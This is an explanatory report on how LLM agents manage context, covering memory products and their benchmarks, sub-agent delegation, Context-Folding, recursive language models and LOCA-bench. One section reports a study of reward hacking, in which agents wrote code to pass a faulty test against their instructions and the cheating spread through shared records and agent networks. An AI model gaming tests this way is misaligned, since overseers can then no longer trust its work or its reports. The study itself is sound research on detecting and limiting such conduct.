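Extraction systems such as *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) use a model to extract facts from conversations and store them in a database. Mem0 could originally update and delete entries, but since April 2026 it has only added them, according to its *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026). When asked a question, it combines searches by meaning, keyword and name, and puts about 7,000 tokens of memories in the context.

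Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, propose storing each fact as a separate object that no model ever summarises again. An object has a subject, a predicate (the property in question), a value and a note of where the fact came from. The program computes its address from the subject and predicate:

key = SHA-256( normalise(subject) ‖ normalise(predicate) ),

where ‖ joins two texts and SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a code of fixed length. A small model reads the user's question and extracts the subject and predicate, the program computes the key and fetches the object, and a larger model writes the answer. This takes under a thousand tokens however many facts there are.

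Zahn and Chana tested the design on 2,000 invented facts about drugs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress the facts into a summary of about 3,000 characters, then asked it about 20 of them. The model answered 8 correctly and replied that it lacked the other 12, while the object store answered all 20. But the summary had room for only 1.5 characters per fact, so it could not have held them all, and a plain file of the facts would also have lost nothing. In a second, more realistic test, they scattered 20 project rules, such as a client's ban on the Redis database, through an 88-turn conversation. The model recalled 91% of the rules after one round of summarising, 62% after two and 46% after three.

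Ordinary embedding search also answered every question in the main test, with up to 10,000 facts. Keys did better only when facts were nearly identical, such as three trials of one drug that differ in year and result. There, embedding search ranked the right document first 20% of the time, while matching on keys found it every time. But when users phrased questions oddly, the small model produced the wrong key 20% of the time. Zahn and Chana also claim that their design costs 252 times less than keeping 7,000 facts in the context, but they price every token as fresh input. With cached input at a tenth of that price, the ratio would be about 25.

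### How ChatGPT's memory reaches the context

According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT uses two kinds of memory. Saved memories are details that the user has explicitly asked it to remember, such as a name or a diet. Chat history is information it gathers from past conversations. If a user once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT may take that into account when asked about lunch.

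ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations since April 2025. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes the result as "insights" gathered from past chats, so the model receives selected information rather than the old transcripts. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* explains that a background process called "dreaming" selects this information. By OpenAI's own measurements, a 2026 redesign raised factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8% and the share of preferences that ChatGPT follows from 55.3% to 71.3%.

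ChatGPT users can read and correct a memory summary, but it may omit details that ChatGPT can draw on, according to OpenAI's help pages as summarised by AI Toolbox (2026). A temporary chat never creates memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

### What the benchmarks ask

The LoCoMo benchmark (2024) has 1,540 commonly scored questions about long conversations between two fictional people. Some are about when something happened or how events in different sessions connect. LongMemEval (2024) has 500 questions about a user's chats with an assistant. Some are about facts that changed, and others are about events that never happened, which the model should decline to answer. BEAM (2026) has 2,000 questions about conversations of up to ten million tokens.

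| Benchmark | Length of history, in tokens | Scores that vendors report for their own products |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 16,000–26,000 | Zep 94.7%, Mem0 92.5%, Dakera 88.2% |
| LongMemEval | about 115,000 | Mem0 94.4%, ByteRover 92.8%, Zep 71.2% |
| BEAM, shorter version | 1 million | Mem0 64.1% |
| BEAM, longer version | 10 million | Mem0 48.6% |

The highest LoCoMo scores are hard to believe. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found 99 errors in the answer key, so a system that answered everything correctly would score about 93.6%, less than Zep reports. For example, the key gives one car's model as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. The auditors also wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and had the model that usually grades LoCoMo score them. It rejected about 89% of wrong names and dates, but accepted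 nearly two thirds of vague answers that had the right topic and none of the details.

### Full histories and plain files against memory products

LoCoMo's conversations fit easily into a modern context window, so a program can skip memory and load everything.

| Test | Full history | Memory products |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, Mem0's 2025 paper | about 73% | Mem0 about 68% |
| LoCoMo, run by Memori Labs | 87.5% | Memori 82.0%, Zep 79.1%, Mem0 62.5% |
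| LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) | 66.6% | StateMem 65.6%, Mem0 59.4% |
| LongMemEval with GPT-4o, listed by Supermemory | 60.2% | Zep 71.2% |

The first three tests are stronger evidence because the full history won even though sellers or developers of a memory system ran them. GPT-4o is the exception, probably because the history nearly fills its 128,000-token window. Memory systems gain a further advantage at a million tokens and more. According to Mem0, BEAM's developers report that their own memory system beat the best long-context models by 3.5% to 12.7%, and the gap grew as conversations got longer.

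Memory also costs less than reloading past sessions, because prompt caches usually expire between sessions. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, loading 115,000 tokens of history to answer one question costs $0.92, while loading 6,800 tokens of memories costs about $0.05.

Letting an agent search files also works well. Letta put LoCoMo's conversations in a file and had an agent running GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, search it. The agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its best version. Letta sells its own agent platform, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its file search also includes an embedding index as well as grep, so the agent was not limited to matching text.

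Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *LongMemEval-V2*. They recorded agents working on websites such as an online shop and an office help desk, and wrote 451 questions that an experienced colleague could answer, for example about a form's quirks or the steps of a procedure. The logs run to 25 million or 115 million tokens, too long for any model to load, so each memory system selects evidence and the same small model answers from it. When Codex searched the logs as files, 69.3% of answers were correct, rising to 72.5% when it also had extra instructions and scripts. The best standard retrieval system reached 48.5%. Part of this gap comes from the models, since the file-searching agents used GPT-5.4 mini with heavy reasoning, while the standard system was a simple vector search. Codex took about three minutes per question, and the vector search took a fraction of a second.

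### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

Mem0's 2025 paper reported a score of 65.99% for Zep on the LoCoMo benchmark, below Mem0's own score. In *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, Zep objected that Mem0 had set up Zep's product wrongly by giving both speakers the role of user, writing dates into the message text instead of the date field, and running searches one at a time. Zep first claimed 84%. Mem0 recalculated this as 58.44%, saying Zep had mishandled a category of trick questions, and Zep then revised its figure to 75.14% (Atlan, 2026).

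Vendors of memory systems still disagree about whose product scores best. In *Agent memory built for production*, Zep reports 94.7% for itself and 91.6% for Mem0 on LoCoMo, while Mem0 reports a lead of more than 20 points over Zep on LongMemEval. Mem0 concedes that such scores aren't comparable, because vendors use different models to write and grade the answers and different ways of reordering search results. Some scores also measure different things. In *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked*, Vectorize, another vendor, points out that MemPalace advertised how often its search found a relevant passage next to rivals' rates of correct answers, which are always lower.

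Comparisons between memory systems mean little unless they come from the same experiment. Zhou and colleagues ran 12 systems on the same tests and found that no design did best on all of them, although two of the researchers work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, one of the systems tested. Zep did best on LongMemEval, and MemOS gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. Keeping the full record worked well on database tasks that depend on the order of earlier steps.

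### A preference that has changed

Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether agents act on the latest version of a fact. In one session a user states a fact, such as an agreed refund, and in a later session the user revises it. In a third session, the agent has to use the new value in a tool call. A program checks that the value appears only in memory, and agents without memory never succeeded. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, each based on about 20 tasks.

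| What the agent received | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| A fact store that overwrites old values | 95% | 75% | 100% |
| Passages from embedding search | 70% | 35% | 45% |

Embedding search returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. Adding it to the fact store made the results worse because it brought back values that the store had replaced. With other models and random seeds, embedding search scored from 30% to 95%, while overwriting scored at least 70%.

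The search returned the latest value in 55 tasks, but the agents used it in only 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra describe the other 25 as cases of ignoring memory, but some of those agents may have picked the old value that the search returned along with the latest one. The agents in Sen and colleagues' tests could see dates and usually chose correctly.

Other systems do worse than their vendors' scores imply. On questions about changed facts, Zhou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 44.4% for Zep, 20.0% for the full history and 15.6% for Mem0. These percentages are consistent with a set of 45 questions, of which Zep answered 20 correctly and Mem0 seven. They tested an older Mem0 design that could overwrite entries. Mem0 reports 93.6% on such questions for its newer, add-only version, but acknowledges that an outdated fact can appear next to its replacement.

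### A fact that is true in one project and false in another

A developer tells an agent that tests run with `make test`, which is right for one project, but another uses `npm test`. Both facts are current, so validity dates don't help, and overwriting would delete a correct one. In Zahn and Chana's scheme, both would have the subject "tests" and the predicate "command", so they would share a key and the second would replace the first. Putting the project's name in the subject solves this, as does keeping a separate memory file in each project's folder.

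A memory system still has to determine how widely a fact applies. If a user says "Keep it short" about an email to a client, the instruction could apply to that email, to everything written to that client or to everything the user writes, and the wording doesn't show which. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) has the system check, as a separate step, whether a retrieved memory is admissible in the current situation. *LongMemEval-V2* includes trick questions based on assumptions that hold on another website but not on the one in question.

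### A wrong inference that keeps returning

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for sugar-free recipes because a relative with diabetes is visiting, and the chatbot wrongly saves a memory that the user has diabetes. The user deletes the memory, but the old conversation still exists, so a process that reviews past chats can make the same mistake again. It can also treat any reply that began "since you have diabetes" as further evidence.

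ChatGPT can draw on copies of the same information in many places. According to OpenAI's instructions, users who want to remove something for good have to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory made from it. Changes can take time to spread, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

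Deletion also leaves no record that the inference was wrong. A stored correction, such as "the recipes were for a guest; the user does not have diabetes", would make the mistake visible to the next review, but it means keeping a note about the user's health. Recording the source of each fact, as Zahn and Chana's objects do, would let a program trust a user's own words over a model's guess. Mem0's newer version, by contrast, gives an agent's confirmation of an action the same weight as a statement from the user. Existing benchmarks give little idea of how often false memories form because, as Mem0 notes, most grade only retrieval.

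### When memory makes answers worse

Outdated entries do measurable harm. In a small test, Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to customer-support memories at a rate of 30%. Task success fell 25 points for the system that combined embedding search with a fact store. It fell 20 points for the fact store alone, though that drop could be due to chance. Contradictory and irrelevant records did little damage.

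Condensing conversations before storing them can also lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues changed only what the LightMem system kept of each conversation. It scored 38.9 on LoCoMo when it kept the user's messages word for word and 15.6 when it kept model-written summaries. Of 11 memory systems, only MemOS got more of LoCoMo's questions about time exactly right than using the full history did, and every system got fewer than 9% exactly right.

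A correct memory can also go unused. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether an agent can state a preference and whether it acts on that preference. In one case, an agent could state a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignored it when planning a spring outing.

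## Sub-agents: splitting a task across separate contexts

Each sub-agent works in its own context and returns only a short result to the lead agent that started it. The pages and files that the sub-agent reads never enter the lead's context, and the lead's history doesn't enter the sub-agent's. Developers call this context isolation.

When one model acts first as a programmer and then as a tester, the two roles aren't isolated, because both read the same history. A script that calls tools keeps results out of the context but filters them by fixed rules, while a sub-agent can read a page and pick out what matters.

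### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a user wants to buy 10,000 batteries and asks an agent to compare four suppliers. Earlier in the conversation she mentioned that she won't buy from firms that outsource production.

1. The lead writes a brief for each supplier. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, recommends including an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. One brief asks whether the first supplier can deliver by March and at what price.
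2. The harness opens a new context with the sub-agent's system prompt, its tool definitions and the brief. The conversation with the user stays behind.
3. The sub-agent searches and reads ten pages. The supplier's website promises delivery in eight weeks, but a recent trade article says fourteen.
4. The sub-agent reports that the supplier delivers in eight weeks at $41 per battery.
5. The harness adds the report to the lead's context as a tool result and drops the sub-agent's context.

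The brief left out the user's rule about outsourcing, so the sub-agent never checked it. The report left out the trade article, so nothing in the lead's context shows that the delivery date is in doubt. To recover the article, the lead would have to suspect a problem and send another sub-agent to read the pages again.

A sub-agent's report can lose information much as compaction does, because in both cases a model writes a summary before anyone knows the next question. Anthropic's remedy is for sub-agents to save their work in files and return only the location, which avoids a "game of telephone". This doesn't help when the sub-agent was given poor instructions, and hand-offs caused many of the grep agent's failures in Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' test.

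### Counting the tokens

Suppose researching each supplier takes ten steps, and each step adds 3,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and an average web page accounts for 2,500. Every context starts with 10,000 tokens. A single agent takes 40 steps and then makes one more call to write a 2,000-token answer.

With four sub-agents, the lead writes four 500-token briefs. Each sub-agent takes its ten steps and makes one more call to write a 1,000-token report. The lead then writes the answer. The table uses the input prices from earlier and the output price of $40 per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

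| | One agent | Lead and four sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest context | 130,000 tokens | 40,000 tokens |
| Tokens read over all calls | 2,870,000 | 1,126,000 |
| Input cost without caching | $22.96 | $9.01 |
| Input cost with caching | $1.85 | $1.95 |
| Output cost | $0.88 | $1.12 |
| Total with caching | $2.73 | $3.07 |
| Calls that must wait for each other | 41 | 13 |

Without caching, splitting the work would save more than half the input cost. Caching makes rereading so cheap that the saving disappears, and the team costs slightly more than a single agent because it stores the openings of five contexts instead of one. The team is still faster, and its largest context is less than a third the size of the single agent's, which should reduce context rot.

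Real teams of sub-agents cost far more than the one in this example. Anthropic found that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The example holds the amount of research fixed, but real sub-agents tend to do more. If each one took 20 steps instead of 10, the bill would be $5.50, about twice that of the single agent.

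### Anthropic's argument for isolation

Anthropic built its research feature around a lead agent that starts several sub-agents at once. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nobody can plan the steps of a research task in advance, because each finding changes what to look for next. The work needs an agent that searches over many turns.
2. Search is a form of compression. The agent reads a great deal and needs to keep only a small part.
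3. Success depends largely on how many tokens the system spends. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.
4. One context can hold only so much. The lead's limit was 200,000 tokens.
5. Sub-agents with their own contexts can spend more tokens at once, and one that starts down a wrong path doesn't mislead the others.

Anthropic concludes that sub-agents suit questions with several independent parts. On its internal research test, a system in which Claude Opus 4 directed Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This system found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a task the single agent failed.

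The company doesn't describe the test's questions or give the two scores. The team presumably also used many more tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of isolation from that of using more tokens. The third premise has a similar weakness, because a correlation between tokens and success doesn't show that a given run would improve with more tokens. A single agent that compacts its history can also use more tokens than its window holds, though not in parallel.

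Anthropic's lead agent delegated poorly at first. When it told its sub-agents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one explored the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early versions of the system also started 50 sub-agents for simple questions. Anthropic then wrote rules into the lead's prompt: one agent for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

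Anthropic considered sub-agents a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend on each other, including most coding tasks.

### Cognition's argument against it

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposing argument a day earlier. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an agent building a copy of *Flappy Bird*. The lead agent assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first builds scenery that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, the second builds a bird that doesn't look like a game character, and the lead agent has to combine them.

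According to Yan, giving both sub-agents the original request isn't enough, because the lead has usually gathered other information from the conversation and its tool calls. He recommended sharing an agent's full history instead of single messages. Even then, two sub-agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may end up in different styles. Yan's principle is that every action carries implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results. He recommended using a single agent with one continuous context, and having a model compress the history of very long tasks.

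Yan gave an example but no measurements. He disagreed with Anthropic less than his article's title suggests, since he accepted Claude Code's sub-agents of the time, which only answered questions and never worked in parallel with the main agent. Sub-agents that write parts of the same program can produce incompatible work, a risk that doesn't arise when they only read about different suppliers.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems now worked at Cognition, provided that only one agent writes and the others advise it. In one of these, a reviewer checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe. Cognition found that the reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code, because it questioned choices the writer had taken for granted and had less text to read. This departs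 from Yan's earlier advice to share everything, but he gives no figures for a reviewer that sees the writer's context.

In another arrangement, a model consults a stronger one on difficult points and sends it a copy of its full context. This worked when both models were among the best available, but Cognition's own smaller model, SWE-1.5, was not good enough at knowing when and what to ask.

Devin can also manage copies of itself that each do part of a larger job. As a manager, it gave instructions that were too detailed given how little it knew about the code, and it wrongly assumed that the copies knew what it knew. Yan still calls unstructured groups of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs,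 but struggle when they work as long-lived equals with no clear hierarchy.

Cursor is more optimistic about large groups of agents. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared the company's old and new groups on building the SQLite database from scratch. The new groups coordinated better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

### Splitting with the same budget

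Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the comparison that Anthropic's test left out. The researchers, at Google and MIT, gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total number of steps. They tested nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four kinds of team:

- agents that work apart, with their outputs simply joined at the end;
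- agents under a lead;
- equals that debate;
- agents under a lead that can also message each other.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, analysts' questions | 34.9% | 63.1%, under a lead |
| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, equals |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, working apart |
| Workbench, office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, equals |
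| SWE-bench Verified, software issues | 52.2% | 51.1%, lead plus messages |
| PlanCraft, crafting in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 34.6%, lead plus messages |

Teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average across all benchmarks and team types. The two coding benchmarks were tested on 20 tasks per setting, so differences of about a point on them aren't meaningful.

The logs show why two of the benchmarks gave opposite results. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The team split this among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the third was doing necessary work. Agents that worked separately scored 70% lower than a single agent. In Finance Agent, one sub-agent could study regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined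 their findings.

On web research, the best team's gain was 9% at an equal token budget, compared with 90.2% in Anthropic's test. The models and questions differ, but the gap suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from using more tokens. On Finance Agent, however, splitting the task helped a great deal without using more tokens.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. It comes from a regression in which the benefit of a larger team is proportional to

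0.040 − 0.236·P,

where P is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be quite different. Workbench is also well above the threshold, and a team of equals still gained slightly there. Whether the parts depend on each other is a better guide. Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score on the paper's measure of complexity, 0.41 and 0.42.

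The paper also reports that teams whose members worked apart "amplified" errors 17.2 times. This number is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of the extra work that failures caused. Measured by failed tasks, the error rates of teams were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of one agent.

### Context-Folding: a branch that keeps only its outcome

Yan's two objections were that sub-agents lack the full history and can't see what the others are doing. Context-Folding, which Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, developed at ByteDance, largely avoids both. The agent has two special tools:

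1. It calls "branch" with a description of a subtask and detailed instructions.
2. It works on the subtask in a branch, where it still sees the main thread, including the results of earlier branches.
3. It calls "return" with a message about the outcome.
4. The harness removes everything the agent did in the branch and adds only the message to the main thread.
5. The agent continues from the main thread. The cached computation up to the branching point remains valid.

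A branch has the main thread's full context, so a careless brief does less harm than it would with an ordinary sub-agent. Branches run one after another, so two of them can't make conflicting choices at the same time. A branch's return message can still omit something important. In one example, four branches reduced a context of 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

The researchers tested the method on an open model with 36 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts. They rewarded correct answers and penalised the model for filling the main thread, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls. The comparison agents used the same base model with ordinary reinforcement learning.

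| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, before and after training | SWE-bench Verified, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, 327,000-token window | 47.8%, 54.0% | 55.2%, 57.4% |
| Summaries, 32,000-token window | 38.6%, 52.7% | 48.8%, 55.0% |
| Context-Folding, 32,000-token window | 42.0%, 62.0% | 49.2%, 58.0% |

Before training, the agent did better when it kept everything in its context, so a developer who adds the two tools to an untrained model shouldn't expect to reach 62.0%. After training, the agent with the tools led by 12 of 150 questions on web research, and its lead on software tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance.

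Sun and colleagues also trained a version that could run several branches at once. It read 110 web pages per question instead of 80, but scored 61.3%, no better than running one branch at a time. They suggest that these questions reward following one line of search in depth, and that broader searches might benefit more from parallel branches.

### Recursive Language Models: the input stays in a variable

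Context-Folding still places the user's input in the main context, which is impossible if the input has ten million tokens. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep it outside. (This is Alex Zhang of MIT, a different researcher from the Zhang who led the work on ACE.) The method works as follows:

1. The harness starts a Python session that remembers its variables, and stores the whole input in one of them.
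2. The main model receives only the input's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest.
3. The model writes code that searches the variable or cuts it into pieces. The code can also call a language model on any piece, with that piece in a fresh context.
4. The harness runs the code and adds only the start and length of any printed output to the main context. One later version, in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), cuts printed output off at 20,000 characters.
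5. The cycle repeats until the code stores an answer in a variable called Final.

Suppose the input is a list of 3,000 questions, and the user wants to know how many ask about a person. No keyword search can decide that, but the model could write:

```
lines = context.split("\n")
parts = [lines[i:i+50] for i in range(0, len(lines), 50)]
task = "How many of these ask about a person? Reply with a number.\n"
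counts = llm_query_batched([task + "\n".join(p) for p in parts])
Final = sum(int(c) for c in counts)
```

This starts 60 model calls with 50 questions each, and none of the 3,000 questions enters the main context. A lead agent that delegates in the ordinary way would have to write 60 briefs itself.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the term "recursive language model" for a simpler design without a Python session. A call opens a new context that contains only the subproblem, and only the answer returns to the calling context.

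Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on three kinds of task. Their BrowseComp-Plus questions come with 1,000 documents, only a few of which are relevant. In OOLONG, the model must classify the entries in a long list and then report counts. OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing almost every pair of entries. GPT-5 was the main model, and GPT-5-mini handled the calls on pieces of the input.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 6–11 million tokens | OOLONG, 131,000 tokens | OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 tokens |
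|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the context | 0.0 (too long) | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compacting agent | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Input in a variable, no model calls on pieces | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| The same, with model calls on pieces | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

The compacting agent reads documents and summarises them whenever its context fills up. It scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. The researchers argue that compaction works when most of the input can safely be discarded, and fails when an answer depends on nearly all of it.

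The second score is poor evidence for that explanation. An input of 32,000 tokens fits in GPT-5's window of 272,000, and GPT-5 also scored 0.1 when given the full text. The failure on OOLONG-Pairs seems to come from asking a model to make thousands of comparisons in one reply, with or without compaction. On BrowseComp-Plus, a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries, so a stronger summarizer might have raised the score.

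In the table, keeping the input outside the context accounts for most of the gain on BrowseComp-Plus, where an ordinary coding agent with the input in a file did best. Calling models on pieces of the input matters more on the two OOLONG tests, though OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions.

The method cost an average of $0.99 per question on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with $0.57 for the compacting agent, and a few runs cost far more. Allowing the called models to make further calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0 at three levels. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, a second level cut the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0, which the researchers attribute to its frequent syntax errors. They did not solve the risk of runaway costs.

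### Conduct that spreads between agents

Agents that see each other's work can copy cheating as well as useful findings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

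Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a file of the code teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Marking the cheat as rejected gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one. An agent can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat, so removing bad attempts from a shared record may work better than labelling them. Honest failures had some effect too, as 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates fail with correct code.

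Handing the next problem to a fresh agent reduced cheating that had already become a habit. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings sharply reduced cheating when the cheats were unlabelled. In a team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two. But when the record showed a cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

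The model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results are weak evidence of how often such cheating starts in ordinary work.

### A thousand agents on one proof

A large team can share results without sharing everything its members read. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a run in which 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led and 999 helped:

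1. The prompt listed 60 statements to prove, with the theorem itself as the last. The agents also received a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof.
2. The lead divided the work and assigned parts to the helpers.
3. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with its own copy of the files. It used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.
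4. Agents submitted finished proofs to a common store, where a program checked them in the proof language Lean.

The team finished in 28.7 hours. Anthropic's first version, in September, took dozens of agents 11 days and about six billion output tokens, with a researcher directing them and a special platform tracking the pieces. The new run used about two billion output tokens, a third as many, and produced a proof one-seventh as long. Those two billion tokens would cost about $80,000 at list prices and fill the model's context window 2,000 times, so no single context could have held the work.

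The task is unusually well suited to splitting because a Lean statement specifies exactly what each piece has to prove. A sub-agent can build on another's result without knowing how it was proved, and Lean rejects invalid proofs. No such check catches the conflicting choices in Yan's *Flappy Bird* example. Yan similarly argues that multi-agent demonstrations tend to have a simple test of success that most real software lacks.

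Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and a shared record solved this in both versions. Comparing the two runs doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed, because the November run also used a newer model and started with the 47 proved results. Martin also mentions runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine, but Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of them because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

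## Comparing the strategies on the same tasks

Many published claims about context strategies compare runs that differ in several ways, as Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem did. To show that one strategy beats another, an experimenter has to give the same model the same tasks and budget, and change only what goes into its context.

### What a fair comparison requires

Scores from systems running on different models can't show which strategy is better. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) presents Scroll, which keeps an agent's full history in a log outside the context and has the model write programs to search it. (This is Yin Lin of Alibaba, not the Lin who wrote about Cursor's agent swarms.) With Qwen3.8-Max, Scroll scored 73.1% on BEAM's ten-million-token conversations, 5.1 points above the best published memory system. But the other systems used different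 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and Lin and colleagues call those systems' scores reference points, not a controlled comparison.

Equal budgets are hard to arrange because a budget can limit the tokens in one context, the number of steps or the money spent, and the choice can change which strategy performs best. *ContextWeaver* (2026) compares strategies on coding tasks under a limit in dollars. Keeping the full history helped on longer tasks, but the growing prompts quickly used up the money. A limit on steps would have put this strategy at less of a disadvantage. The paper's own method spends about $0.48 per task on model-written summaries, on top of the agent's $0.60, so its developers also ran a rival method, which keeps only the most recent messages, with $1.08.

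Small test sets add noise to the comparison. With 75 tasks and success rates near 35%, two strategies have to differ by about 15 percentage points for a standard significance test to detect the difference, assuming independent runs. Comparing the strategies task by task can detect smaller differences, but few papers do this.

### LOCA-bench: the same task in a larger world

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) is a test that lengthens an agent's context without changing its instructions. In one task, the agent collects final exam dates from email and Canvas, a website for university courses, and enters them in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and emails from templates, and lengthens the context by generating more of them, along with more distracting messages.

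The researchers measure the size of this simulated world by running a script that makes all the tool calls an agent would need, then counting the tokens in the results. They use seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each size has 15 tasks, each in five random versions, and a program checks the final state of the files and databases.

A larger world also has more exams to enter, so a lower score at a larger size reflects extra work as well as context rot. This doesn't affect comparisons between strategies at the same size.

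With no context management, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 96.0% at 8,000 tokens to 14.7% at 256,000, and GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. Beyond 96,000 tokens, most agents stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. One agent fetched the first 100 products of a shop that had more than 200, found no match and ended the task.

Zeng and colleagues then fixed the window size at 128,000 tokens and varied the strategy. After each tool call, "space notices" show the model how much of its window is left.

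| Strategy | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 21.3% | 38.7% | 10.7% |
| Clearing old tool results | 24.0% | 40.0% | 12.0% |
| Deleting old reasoning | 28.0% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Compaction | 24.0% | 36.0% | 13.3% |
| Space notices | 33.3% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Memory files | 30.7% | 44.0% | 8.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 30.7% | 49.3% | 24.0% |

Calling tools from code helped all three models and shortened their runs. It also raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 34.0% to 40.0%. Each task is worth 1.3 points, so most of the other differences are only a small number of tasks. For example, space notices gave Gemini nine more successes and DeepSeek five fewer.

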